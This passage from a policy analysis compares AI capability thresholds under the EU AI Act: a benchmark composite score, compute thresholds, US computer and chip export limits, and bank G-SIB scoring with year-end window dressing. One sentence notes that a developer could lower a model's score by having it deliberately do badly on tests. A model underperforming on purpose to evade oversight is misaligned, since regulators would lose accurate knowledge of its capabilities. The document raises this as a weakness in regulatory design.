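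The regulator can freeze the averages, spreads and weights between updates, so a new release from one company wouldn't change another company's score before the next update. Until then, this avoids one of the main drawbacks of using principal component analysis in a legal rule.

### Which models cross the threshold

Nine of the 33 models score at least as high as GPT-4o, including GPT-4o itself. These are some of the results, with the benchmarks in per cent:

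| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH level 5 | HumanEval | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 79.2 | 66.2 | 95.2 | 97.0 | 3.11 |
| o1-preview | 81.3 | 71.7 | 73.0 | 95.1 | 2.79 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.5 | 56.1 | 56.6 | 93.9 | 1.78 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 71.4 | 44.9 | 60.3 | 82.3 | 1.11 |
| GPT-4o | 73.5 | 43.9 | 47.6 | 90.2 | 0.99 |
| Mistral Large | 69.7 | 41.9 | 55.6 | 86.6 | 0.94 |
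| GPT-4o mini | 63.2 | 44.4 | 52.1 | 87.8 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 73.2 | 35.9 | 45.2 | 82.9 | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.9 | 7.1 | 26.5 | 22.6 | −2.66 |

The formula matters little here, because a plain average of the four results puts the same nine models at or above GPT-4o. Hobbhahn and colleagues offer a similar, simpler version and expect it to lose very little accuracy. The regulator could also set the weights in that version itself.

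The reference model matters far more. If the regulator chose o1-preview instead of GPT-4o, only two of the 33 models would qualify.

The oddest result is that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, came third from last. Hobbhahn and colleagues explain that it kept running out of tokens, the units of text a model produces, before it submitted an answer. They warn that there may be other such cases, and there probably are, since QwQ-32B-Preview scored 2.7 per cent on MMLU-Pro, where random guessing would earn about 10 per cent.

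The table is meant as a proof of concept. A real regulator would presumably catch a failure this obvious, but a subtler one would be harder to spot. Failed runs also affect other models' scores, because they change the averages and spreads used to calculate every score.

To save money, the proposal tests weaker models less. A model that scores below 65 per cent on MMLU-Pro would need no further testing and would legally count as lacking high-impact capabilities. The next tier sets minimums of 40 per cent on GPQA-diamond and 45 per cent on MATH. These percentages are illustrative. Only models that pass both tiers take the remaining tests, including the expensive ones for agents. In the example, the first tier would exempt 19 of the 33 models from further testing without exempting any of the nine.

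But one of those 19 would be DeepSeek-R1, because it failed a test. The tiers also work like a rule that a model must pass every part, which is much better suited to checking whether a model is competent than whether it is hazardous. A specialised coding agent that scored 64 per cent on MMLU-Pro would be exempt before anybody tested it on coding.

### How robust is the ranking?

Hobbhahn and colleagues call their method "clearly sufficiently robust for all practical intents and purposes". They altered the data in several ways and compared the new rankings with the original using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The 33 models form 528 pairs, so a tau of 0.91 means that 23 pairs changed order.

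| Change to the data | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Random error of 2.5 points on every result | 0.97 |
| Random error of 5 points | 0.91 |
| One benchmark removed | 0.91 to 0.93 |
| Two benchmarks removed | 0.80 to 0.88 |
| 10 models removed (average of 100 runs) | 0.99 |
| 30 models removed (average of 100 runs) | 0.81 |

These figures are good for a ranking but less reassuring for a threshold, because tau counts a swap at the bottom of the table as heavily as a swap at the threshold, where legal status changes. If the regulator removed MATH and kept the other three weights as published, Qwen2.5-72B would fall below GPT-4o and no longer be subject to the duties. If it removed MMLU-Pro instead, Mistral Large and GPT-4o mini would rise above GPT-4o and become subject to them.

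Measurement error has a similar effect. Mistral Large misses the threshold by 0.05, and 1.6 more points on GPQA-diamond would put it over. If every result had an independent error with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the smallest value in the study, Mistral Large would have about a 35 per cent chance of crossing a fixed threshold by luck, and Qwen2.5-72B would have about a 19 per cent chance of falling below it. Hobbhahn and colleagues consider errors of this size large, but they propose only one run of MMLU-Pro and three of each of the other question-and-answer tests. More runs would reduce the errors.

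The annex that reports these tests is more cautious than the main text. It describes them as preliminary, notes known problems and includes a call for more rigorous analysis.

### The case for the score, and its limits

The best argument for the proposal is that it is practical, because developers usually run benchmarks like these anyway and could work out their own status by putting the results into the equation. The score should also reflect differences that training compute misses. For example, two models trained with the same compute can differ a lot in capability because one had better data.

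Hobbhahn and colleagues also argue that the exact choice of benchmarks shouldn't matter too much, because models tend to rank similarly on different ones. Their data support this only partly. The first principal component explained 69 per cent of the variation and the first three explained 93 per cent, less than in the 2024 paper. A single score therefore leaves out nearly a third of the variation in just four benchmarks, none of which tests agents.

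Outside experts wrote the study, and it does not represent the Commission's position. They admit that nobody has fully shown how to interpret the score, and that it depends on which models and benchmarks go into it. They recommend that any policy based on the score let regulators switch to better methods later. They leave open whether the method is suitable for classifying models as systemic risks under the Act.

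None of the six benchmarks directly tests whether a model can help somebody attack a computer network or make a biological weapon. This omission is defensible under the Act's definition, which compares a model's capabilities with those of the most advanced models. It is harder to justify under Recital 111, which also calls for strong predictors of systemic risk.

In a companion study, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, one of the three researchers, Vanschoren (2025), likewise writes that high capability does not necessarily mean high risk, and that a model behind the frontier can still have dangerous tendencies. He would use the basket of benchmarks as a first screen, alongside cheap tests for manipulation and loss of control. Models that exceed a capability threshold, and models for sensitive fields such as medical diagnosis, would then take tests for specific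 dangers. He concedes that many of those tests are immature.

This is a more convincing role for the score, because a model just above the threshold would face more tests rather than an immediate change of legal status. A low score could still wrongly end the inquiry, but Vanschoren's extra tests and his exception for sensitive fields reduce that risk.

### A GPT-4o threshold in late 2026

By late 2026, a threshold at GPT-4o's level would no longer identify the most advanced models. GPT-4o scores below 130 on Epoch AI's index, while the 2026 releases on the September list all score above 142. The index and the proposed composite use different benchmarks, but the gap is so large that all of those releases would very likely beat GPT-4o on the composite too.

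Hobbhahn and colleagues wrote that OpenAI's o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would already be a more realistic reference by July 2025. They recommended updating the benchmarks, threshold, models and test instructions every six months.

Raising the threshold is difficult because the composite score cannot exceed 4.90, which is full marks on all four benchmarks. In early 2025 o3-mini had already reached 3.11, leaving about 1.8 points for all later progress, less than the gap between GPT-4o and o3-mini. HumanEval and MATH could contribute only about a tenth of those 1.8 points. According to the study, HumanEval probably no longer separated the best models by May 2025, and MMLU-Pro was likely to follow before long. GPQA-diamond had the most room left for improvement.

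None of the six benchmarks appears in version 5.0.1 of the Artificial Analysis index, which was in use in late 2026. This is only indirect evidence, since the company had its own reasons for choosing its tests. But together, these signs suggest that few if any of the four benchmarks in the example still separate the leading models well. There is less evidence about the two agent benchmarks, because the example contains no results for them.

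Saturation does little harm if the threshold stays at GPT-4o's level, since the tests only need to distinguish models near that level. It becomes a serious problem once the regulator moves the threshold to the frontier. The regulator then needs harder tests, which require new weights, a new equation and a new reference score.

The study's rule for retiring benchmarks may also be too slow. It counts a benchmark as saturated when the three best models are within one percentage point of the maximum. In the example, the best result on HumanEval was 97.0 per cent, so the rule would have kept the benchmark even though Hobbhahn and colleagues doubted that it was still useful. The rule does let the regulator assume a lower maximum when a benchmark contains faulty questions.

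Regular updates would also release some models from their duties, because the Act's definition is relative. A model that could help an attacker in January can still do so in July, though. The argument for releasing it is that attackers may by then have better models, so restricting the old one achieves less. A regulator that accepts this argument should say so when it publishes the threshold.

### What the Commission has done since

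The European Commission considered benchmarks but chose compute for now. It published its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* in July 2025, after the outside experts had given their input but before the Joint Research Centre published their studies. On the broader question of which models are general-purpose at all, the guidelines describe training compute as an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. The Commission still prefers it because developers can estimate it fairly easily, but says in a footnote that it may take benchmarks into account in future.

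The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but did not change Article 51. The consolidated text still contains the compute threshold and the power to adopt delegated acts, but no benchmark score.

A composite score could gain influence without a delegated act, through the procedure for contesting the compute presumption. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold, or of learning that a model will reach it. The developer can rebut the presumption in that notification, and a low composite score would be an obvious piece of evidence to include. The Commission then decides whether to accept the rebuttal. Since August 2026 it has also had the power to enforce the duties with fines.

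The EU's recent work on evaluation focuses on examining individual models. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out how the Commission evaluates general-purpose models and selects independent experts to help. The AI Act Service Desk says a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive when the Commission considers designating it. It also mentions a tender for evaluating the safety and security of AI agents.

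In November 2026 the European Commission's *Call for participants* invited experts to a workshop on "embedded evaluations", planned for January 2027. In an embedded evaluation, outside evaluators study a developer's models, staff and documents over an extended period, with access similar to an employee's. This costs far more than running six public benchmarks, but evaluators can look for dangers the benchmarks don't cover and notice when a test has failed.

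## What have compute thresholds shown about single-number triggers?

The Commission prefers compute, and the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois also rely on it. The United States has long used the number of operations a machine can perform per second to decide which computers and chips need an export licence. None of these numbers averages test results, but all have had legal force, one since the 1990s, so there is a record of what happens to a threshold after a government adopts it.

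### Counting the operations

Training compute is a total rather than a speed, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares it to the distance a car has travelled. The Commission's guidelines let developers estimate it from either their chip use or the model's architecture, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*.

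The first method multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they reach in practice, and the length of the run. Suppose a developer runs 20,000 chips for 90 days, and each chip could do 10^15 operations per second but averages 40 per cent of that. The total is about 6.2 × 10^25 operations.

The second method estimates training compute from the size of the model and its training text. For a standard language model, the total is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Epoch AI lists the same figure.

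*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), another study for the Joint Research Centre, recommends that developers report both estimates, because a large gap between them would suggest a mistake or a false declaration. It also warns that no standard method covers every kind of model.

The total also depends on which operations are counted. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* explains that the EU includes fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. Most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text. A model publicly listed as below the threshold could therefore exceed it under EU law.

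### Is compute hard to fake?

Lawmakers had good reasons to choose compute. A developer knows the figure before release, and usually before training. Compute also costs money, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies without the law having to define "small". And a developer couldn't easily build a strong model with very little compute, at least with the methods available at the time.

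Erben and colleagues suggest catching false declarations by checking them against cloud providers' records, monitoring large computing clusters and protecting whistleblowers, but they doubt that thorough verification is feasible without new laws or international agreements.

They also suggest looking for models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. Epoch AI has effectively tried this, because many developers publish nothing about their training runs and it has to estimate their compute. It fits a curve relating benchmark scores to compute for models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to estimate compute for the others. When it tested the method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

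The method's estimates are too rough to settle a case near the threshold. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B used 7.9 × 10^24 operations, but the method put it at 1.5 × 10^25, above the EU threshold of 10^25. For DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was 4.6 times too high. The method therefore cannot always distinguish a developer that trains efficiently from one that underreports its compute.

### The thresholds and the models above them

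The EU's rebuttable presumption starts at 10^25 operations. The three American states set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, alongside their revenue tests. The American figure comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order, which has since been revoked. Maldonado points out that no model on the market had crossed 10^26 at the time.

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 operations and another 22 that it could not rule out. It rated only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision. For eight models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3, it gave no figure and relied on performance and the developer's resources. Inflection-2, one of the better-documented cases, had a reported total of 1.0 × 10^25. The AI Act applies to models above 10^25, so this rounded figure is not precise enough to show whether Inflection-2 would be covered.

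Models had only recently begun to cross the higher threshold of 10^26 FLOP. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first in Epoch AI's data to do so, with an estimated 4.6 × 10^26. Claude Opus 4 had probably crossed it too, but that estimate was speculative.

Forecasters expect both lines to cover far more models:

- **10^25:** Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, expect between 103 and 306 models by the end of 2028.
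- **10^26:** Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. Its conservative and aggressive scenarios for 2030 give 61 and 528.

These are projections from early 2025, and the range is wide. But even in the conservative scenario, a threshold that covered one confirmed model in 2025 would cover about 60 in 2030. Epoch AI also counts models by training run, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built from V3, count as one. A regulator that counted each version separately would have more models to review.

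### Should the threshold go up or down?

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's compute threshold to 10^26 FLOP. They think the current threshold covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and that compute works best for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

Better algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold over time. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* cites research finding that, for language models, algorithmic progress has the same effect as doubling the compute budget every nine months. At that rate, a result that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 in about two and a half years. A threshold meant to mark a fixed level of danger would have to fall tenfold over that time to keep matching the same capability.

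Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. It must rise to keep covering the same number of models, but it must fall to cover every model that can do a particular dangerous thing, in which case the number of regulated models will grow even faster than in the forecasts. Erben and colleagues put this question to regulators and leave it open, which seems right because data on compute can't settle what the law should aim to do.

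One alternative is a threshold that moves with the largest known training run, for instance one set at a tenth of its compute. When Grok-3 held that record, the threshold would have been 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Six of the 25 models with numerical estimates on Epoch AI's list would have been above it. Epoch AI's median projection is that 11 notable models released in 2030 will be within a factor of ten of the largest run, which is far more manageable than 235.

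A moving threshold can stop covering models that have not become any safer. If one company trained a model with 10^28 operations, for example, the threshold would jump to 10^27 and most of its competitors would immediately drop out of the regime. Erben and colleagues mention a steadier version based on the overall trend among frontier models.

In practice, the thresholds have not moved. France and Germany pushed the Commission to raise the EU's threshold in 2025, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), and experts including Yoshua Bengio supported revising it. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. But in April the Commission had still not committed to a change, according to *AI model providers'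 outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The threshold was still 10^25 when the rules became enforceable on 2 August.

The Commission could easily have raised the threshold by delegated act, but it left this single power of ten unchanged despite three years of rapid progress and pressure from two large member states. Regulators therefore seem unlikely to keep up with a composite score that needs new tests and weights every six months.

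In March 2026, New York amended its RAISE Act to adopt California's wording. The amendments removed a $100 million floor for compute costs and the coverage of distilled models, but kept the compute threshold. California's law requires only an annual reassessment of its definition.

### Distillation, fine-tuning and reasoning

Distillation means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small model gains much of the large one's ability with a fraction of the compute, so its own training compute is a poor measure of what it can do. The EU has partly addressed this problem. The Commission also counts the original model's compute when deciding whether a distilled model is general-purpose, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

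Fine-tuning raises a similar problem, because somebody has to decide when a modified model becomes a new one. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes the EU's indicative test, under which a company that modifies a model becomes its provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, more than many complete models need. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, and the model is one with systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. In this example, a company that knows the original figure may use almost four times as much compute as one that doesn't before taking on a provider's duties.

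A third is a high bar when changes that use little compute can matter. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* cites estimates that many improvements made after the main training run improve a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would, while using far less compute.

Reasoning models widen the gap further because they use extra compute each time they answer a question, and training totals don't include it. Each earlier GPT model was roughly a hundred times larger than the last, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, and GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations to continue that pattern. Instead, it used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* attributes this to OpenAI's focus on the later stages of training.

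Nobody outside OpenAI could say with confidence whether GPT-5, its flagship model, was above or below the threshold of 10^26 operations that California adopted weeks after the model's release. Epoch AI estimated in mid-2025 that training GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10^25 operations. If that was about right, and GPT-5 used no more compute than GPT-4.5, then GPT-5 was below the threshold. But the estimate was rough, and counting all the later training might give a higher total. Epoch AI also expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs with its next flagship.

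### Compute as an initial filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler gave the main defence of compute thresholds in 2024. They argued that regulators should use training compute as an initial filter to find models that deserve a closer look, but should not use it alone to decide what precautions a developer must take. The same year, Sara Hooker called the thresholds shortsighted because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly.

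The filter can be tested directly against measured capability. The table lists Epoch AI's compute figures beside the composite scores that Hobbhahn and colleagues calculated for the EU, with GPT-4o as the example threshold.

| Model | Training compute | Above 10^25? | Composite score | At or above GPT-4o? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | No figure | Probably not | 3.11 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | No | 1.11 | Yes |
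| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | 0.99 | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | 0.52 | No |

The model with the highest composite score of all 33 in that study, o3-mini, was probably below the EU's compute line, since Epoch AI judges it too small to have crossed. Llama 3.1 405B used nearly five times as much compute as Qwen2.5-72B and scored lower. (The figure for GPT-4o comes from its benchmark results, so its row is partly circular.)

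This supports Hooker, and so does the evidence on specialised models. When researchers set the drug discovery tool MegaSyn to look for toxic molecules, it found tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. Such tools need so little compute that Biden's order gave models trained mainly on biological sequences a separate threshold of 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general one. The state laws that Maldonado describes have only the general threshold.

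Compute also doesn't reliably predict when a model will gain a particular ability. More compute lowers a model's average error during training quite smoothly, but particular abilities can improve suddenly. Early versions of GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic until about 2 × 10^22 operations, and then improved sharply. Some researchers think such jumps appear partly because answers are marked simply as right or wrong. That kind of marking is appropriate for many dangers, since an attack on a computer network, for example, either works or fails.

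Heim and Koessler's case for compute thresholds is stronger than this list suggests, because they never claimed that compute measures risk. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list included flagship models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, so a regulator that started with it would have been looking at the right companies. The EU can also designate a model below the threshold, so it can correct a miss such as o3-mini. The case is weaker for a law that exempts every model below its threshold.

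A fixed compute threshold also becomes a weaker filter every year. A filter is useful if it leaves few enough models for a regulator to examine closely, and a few hundred is probably too many. When the US government intervened in the release of particular models in 2026, it was concerned about their cyber abilities, which no count of computing operations would have revealed.

### Licensing computers by theoretical speed

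American export officials had run into most of these difficulties by 2002. During the 1990s, companies needed a licence to sell powerful computers to many countries, because foreign governments could use them to design weapons or break codes. The rule relied on a formula called Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), which rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

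CTP was a small composite index, with weights and an aggregation rule of its own. It took the peak speed of each processor and multiplied it by a factor for word length, the number of binary digits the processor handles at once:

Factor = 1/3 + (word length / 96)

A 64-bit processor got full credit and a 32-bit one got two thirds. The formula then added the processors' ratings together, counting the fastest in full and giving each additional one that shared memory with it a weight of 0.75. Processors without shared memory had weights that depended on the speed of their connections.

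Four 64-bit processors rated at 2,000 MTOPS each counted as a 6,500-MTOPS computer (2,000 + 0.75 × 6,000), and a fifth raised the total to 8,000. The 1996 rules set a limit of 7,000 MTOPS for sales to civilian buyers in China or Russia without an individual licence, so these buyers could get the four-processor machine without one but not the five-processor machine. The rating required no test, so a manufacturer could not manipulate the result by preparing for one.

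The limit didn't last. These are the levels that presidents announced for civilian buyers in that group of countries:

| Announced | Limit in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| 1995 (in force 1996) | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The government raised the limit five times in two and a half years, for a 27-fold rise overall. It did this mostly to keep up with the market. Commercial computers were getting faster, and a fixed limit would soon have required licences for fairly ordinary business machines. A computer that needed a licence in 1998 because it was supposedly dangerous could be sold without one in 2002, though it was just as useful for designing weapons.

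Buyers could also get around the limit by linking several computers that each fell below it. The US General Accounting Office concluded in December 2000 that this made controls on individual machines ineffective, and it called the MTOPS measure outdated.

In April 2006 the Commerce Department replaced CTP with Adjusted Peak Performance (APP). The new formula counts only calculations on numbers of 64 bits or more. It multiplies each processor's peak speed by a weight and adds up the results. The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers, and 0.3 for all others. The first limit was 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second. A computer with a peak of 2 trillion operations per second scored 1.8 if it used vector processors and 0.6 if it did not, so only the vector machine needed a licence. The weights put two machines with the same raw speed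 on different sides of the limit, just as a weight separated Models A and B.

### Chips designed to fit under the limit

APP was a poor guide to AI chips, which do most of their work on numbers of 16 bits or fewer. In October 2022 the Commerce Department therefore wrote a separate rule for exports to China. A chip needed a licence if it met both of two conditions:

- Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of those operations, was at least 4,800.
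- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

Nvidia's A100 needed a licence. It did 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives 4,992 (312 × 16), and exchanged data at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia then made the A800, which calculated just as fast but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second, and did not need a licence. The company made the H800 from its much faster H100 in the same way.

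The government was trying to identify a hazard, but it used a pass-every-part rule, which covered only chips that crossed both lines. A chip could avoid the rule by falling below either line, and Nvidia chose the one that mattered less to its customers. An any-part rule, requiring a licence for chips that crossed either line, would have covered both products.

The government closed the gap in October 2023 by dropping the data exchange condition and requiring a licence for any chip with 4,800 points or more. It also required a licence for chips with at least 1,600 points if their density was at least 5.92 points per square millimetre. The density rule was aimed at buyers who might combine many small chips. For example, a chip with 1,600 points and an area of 250 square millimetres needs a licence because its density is 6.4. A lower tier began at 2,400 points for less dense chips.

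Nvidia's next product for China, the H20, had 2,368 points. It was much slower than the H100 at calculation, but it could read from its memory faster, which is very useful when a model is answering questions. The rule didn't measure memory speed. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence anyway, citing its memory and data exchange speeds, but it allowed sales again later that year. In January 2026 the Commerce Department moved to case-by-case review for some considerably faster chips, and its conditions included a limit on memory speed.

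Each version of the rule left out something that the next had to add. The rule still partly succeeded, because Nvidia had to give up real performance each time. The Commerce Department could also rewrite the formula within about a year, far quicker than the EU has been with its threshold.

### Compute compared with test scores

A company that wants a lower number on an input measure generally has to give something up. The A800 chip, for example, really was slower at exchanging data. This makes input measures harder to fake than benchmark scores, which a developer can raise or lower without changing what a model can do for its users.

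A developer that stays under a compute limit may still build the kind of capable model that the government was worried about. DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, chips that Nvidia had designed to fit under the 2022 US export limit. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold. R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built from V3, came close to OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks in January 2025. Neither the chip limit nor the compute threshold would have flagged R1, but properly run tests would have.

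Because a composite score measures results, it would register progress from better algorithms or distillation at once, without a correction. It could also account for the compute a model uses to answer. But it would lose the protection against manipulation that makes compute attractive as a trigger, since a developer could get a low score by having its model deliberately do badly on the tests.

Compute and capability scores are more useful together because each can expose an error in the other. If a model scores high but its developer declared little compute, the developer may have been efficient or may have made a false declaration. If a model trained with 4 × 10^26 operations scores poorly, it needs a second test before anyone treats it as harmless.

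## What do composite scores in bank regulation show?

Training compute is a single input, so experience with compute thresholds is only indirect evidence about scores with several components. Bank regulation is a closer precedent because supervisors use composite scores and ratings to decide how much capital a bank must hold and whether it may expand. Economists have studied how banks respond to them.

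### The score for systemically important banks

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners and absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments wanted banks whose failure would damage the wider economy to hold extra capital. The Basel Committee, an international body of bank supervisors, scores the world's largest banks every year to identify such banks.

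The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* defines a bank's score on each indicator as the bank's share of the total for all banks in the sample, so a bank with 3 per cent of the total gets 300 points. The committee averages the indicator scores within each of five categories, then averages the category scores with equal weights. The last column shows the committee's hypothetical bank.

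| Category | Indicators | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures | 250 |
| Interconnectedness | Claims on other financial firms, debts to them, securities issued | 208 |
| Substitutability | Payments, assets held in custody for clients, underwriting | 837, capped at 500 |
| Complexity | Privately traded derivatives, hard-to-value assets, securities held for trading or sale | 392 |
| Cross-border activity | Foreign claims, foreign liabilities | 63 |

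This bank scores 283. Any bank with at least 130 points counts as globally systemically important and must hold extra capital, set as a percentage of its risk-weighted assets (its assets after riskier ones have been counted more heavily). According to the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*, the surcharge depends on which "bucket" the score falls into:

| Score | Surcharge |
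|---|---|
| 130–229 | 1.0% |
| 230–329 | 1.5% |
| 330–429 | 2.0% |
| 430–529 | 2.5% |
| 530–629 | 3.5% |

If the example bank had €400 billion of risk-weighted assets, it would need €6 billion of extra capital. The EU wrote the average, the cap and the cut-off of 130 into a regulation, which Eurlexa (2016) reproduces.

The committee uses this score to measure a hazard, which it clearly defines as the damage a bank's failure would do. It deliberately left out how likely the bank is to fail.

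The committee capped the substitutability score because, when it tried the formula on three years of data, the category affected banks that dominate payments, custody or underwriting more than intended. The category's real influence was larger than its stated weight of 20 per cent. Paruolo and colleagues found the same problem with some indicators in university rankings. Without the cap, the example bank would score 350 and face a 2.0 per cent surcharge. It holds a fifth of the sample's custody assets, and that indicator alone would add 133 points, enough to pass the cut-off.

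The cap keeps the whole category from adding more than 100 points, so a bank that handled most of the world's payments and did little else would stay below 130.

The committee can correct such a case because supervisors may add a bank whose score is below the cut-off, but they may override the formula only in exceptional cases and with documented evidence. A bank's home supervisor needs a stronger justification to lower the requirement than to raise it, while other authorities need a stronger justification to raise it. This is a sensible precaution against governments favouring their own banks, and an AI regulator might need a similar one.

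Scoring banks by their share of the total also prevents the drift that affects compute thresholds. The sample's total exposures grew from about €66 trillion at the end of 2013 to €112 trillion at the end of 2024. If a bank had stayed at €2 trillion, its size score would have fallen from 302 to 178. The cut-off can therefore stay at 130 without catching more banks every year just because the industry grows. An AI regulator couldn't easily copy this, because models don't hold shares of a total amount of cyber skill.

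### Shrinking for the year-end

Most of the indicators describe a bank's position on one day, usually 31 December. A bank can therefore lower its score by shrinking for a few days, a practice called window dressing. For example, a bank might score 234 and hold €30 trillion of the sample's €800 trillion in derivatives. If it cuts its derivatives by a fifth over the new year, its score drops to 229 and its surcharge falls from 1.5 to 1.0 per cent of risk-weighted assets. If those assets total €400 billion, the bank needs €2 billion less capital.

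Behn, Mangiante and colleagues examined window-dressing in a 2018 paper for the European Central Bank, *Does the G-SIB framework incentivise window-dressing behaviour?* The same four economists later found, in *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest* (2022), that systemically important banks reduce a range of activities at year-end and get lower capital requirements as a result. The reductions were larger in banks that had more to gain from a lower score and in those that could adjust their balance sheets more easily.

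Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik (2021), in *Is window dressing by banks systemically important?*, estimated quarterly scores for a large sample of EU banks to see what happened around the reporting date. They found that systemically important banks shrank enough at year-end to lower their surcharges or avoid the designation, mainly by cutting their derivatives and their dealings with other financial firms.

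Many banks slow down in late December anyway, so *Do G-SIBs engage in window-dressing behavior?* (Pliszka and Schlam, 2025) compared systemically important banks with other banks around the world. The systemically important banks cut the relevant exposures by roughly twice as much and reversed the cuts early the next year. The pattern was strongest in banks that were close to a bucket threshold or already had a high surcharge, which is hard to explain by a seasonal slowdown.

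If the other banks' cuts reflect the normal seasonal pattern, about half of the systemically important banks' reduction is unexplained. That fits fairly well with *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, research for the Basel Committee by Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024). It attributed around half of the observed year-end contractions to window dressing, according to FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank 'window dressing'*.

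Window dressing also affects banks that don't do it, because scores are shares of a total. When a few banks shrink their positions, every other bank's share rises. Naylor (2024) warns that this can lead regulators to misidentify systemically important banks and misallocate capital among them. An AI threshold set relative to other companies' models would have the same weakness.

Finadium's *Basel Committee consults on G-SIB window dressing* describes the committee's March 2024 proposal to use averages over the reporting year instead of year-end values. Three financial trade associations, GFMA, IIF and ISDA, replied that the proposal lacked robust evidence of window dressing. Their objection looks weak now that several studies with different samples have found the same pattern. On 16 October 2026 the Basel Committee (2026) published its final amendments on window dressing and opened a consultation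 on the wider methodology. The amendments came eight years after the European Central Bank article, even though the problem was easy to describe and the banks' data were already available.

### The American version

The United States calculates two scores for its largest banks and applies whichever gives the higher surcharge. One closely follows the Basel formula. The other replaces substitutability with a measure of short-term borrowing from financial markets, which can vanish in a crisis. It also multiplies each bank's own figures by fixed coefficients, so growth raises a bank's score even if its market share stays the same.

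*The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal* (Campbell, Flowers and colleagues, 2026), written for the large banks' trade group, argues that these fixed values have raised surcharges because the economy grew, not because the banks became more important to the system. In March 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) proposed lowering the coefficients once and then adjusting them every year for economic growth and inflation. Jones Day's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework* (2026) says the proposal would reduce the average surcharge from 2.7 to 2.3 per cent. Better Markets (2026), which advocates stricter financial regulation, opposes the reduction and wants capital requirements to rise.

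Indexing a threshold and lowering the burden are separate decisions. The Federal Reserve could index the coefficients from now on without first cutting them. An AI regulator that updated an old threshold would face the same temptation to relax the rule and present the change as a technical correction.

Two other parts of the proposal would reduce window dressing. Banks would report several indicators as daily or monthly averages, according to Forvis Mazars' *U.S. Reg Capital Framework Targeted Recalibration with Strategic Implications*. The surcharge would change in steps of 0.1 percentage points instead of 0.5, so dropping just below a threshold would cut a bank's surcharge by only a fifth as much.

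The banks disagreed about the formula. The measure of short-term borrowing currently divides a bank's borrowing by its risk-weighted assets, and the Federal Reserve proposed to stop dividing by those assets. Volkova (2026), in *Clash of titans*, reports that Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley supported the change, while JPMorganChase and Bank of America raised concerns. AI developers would presumably argue similarly over a composite score, each making a technical case for the version that suits its own models.

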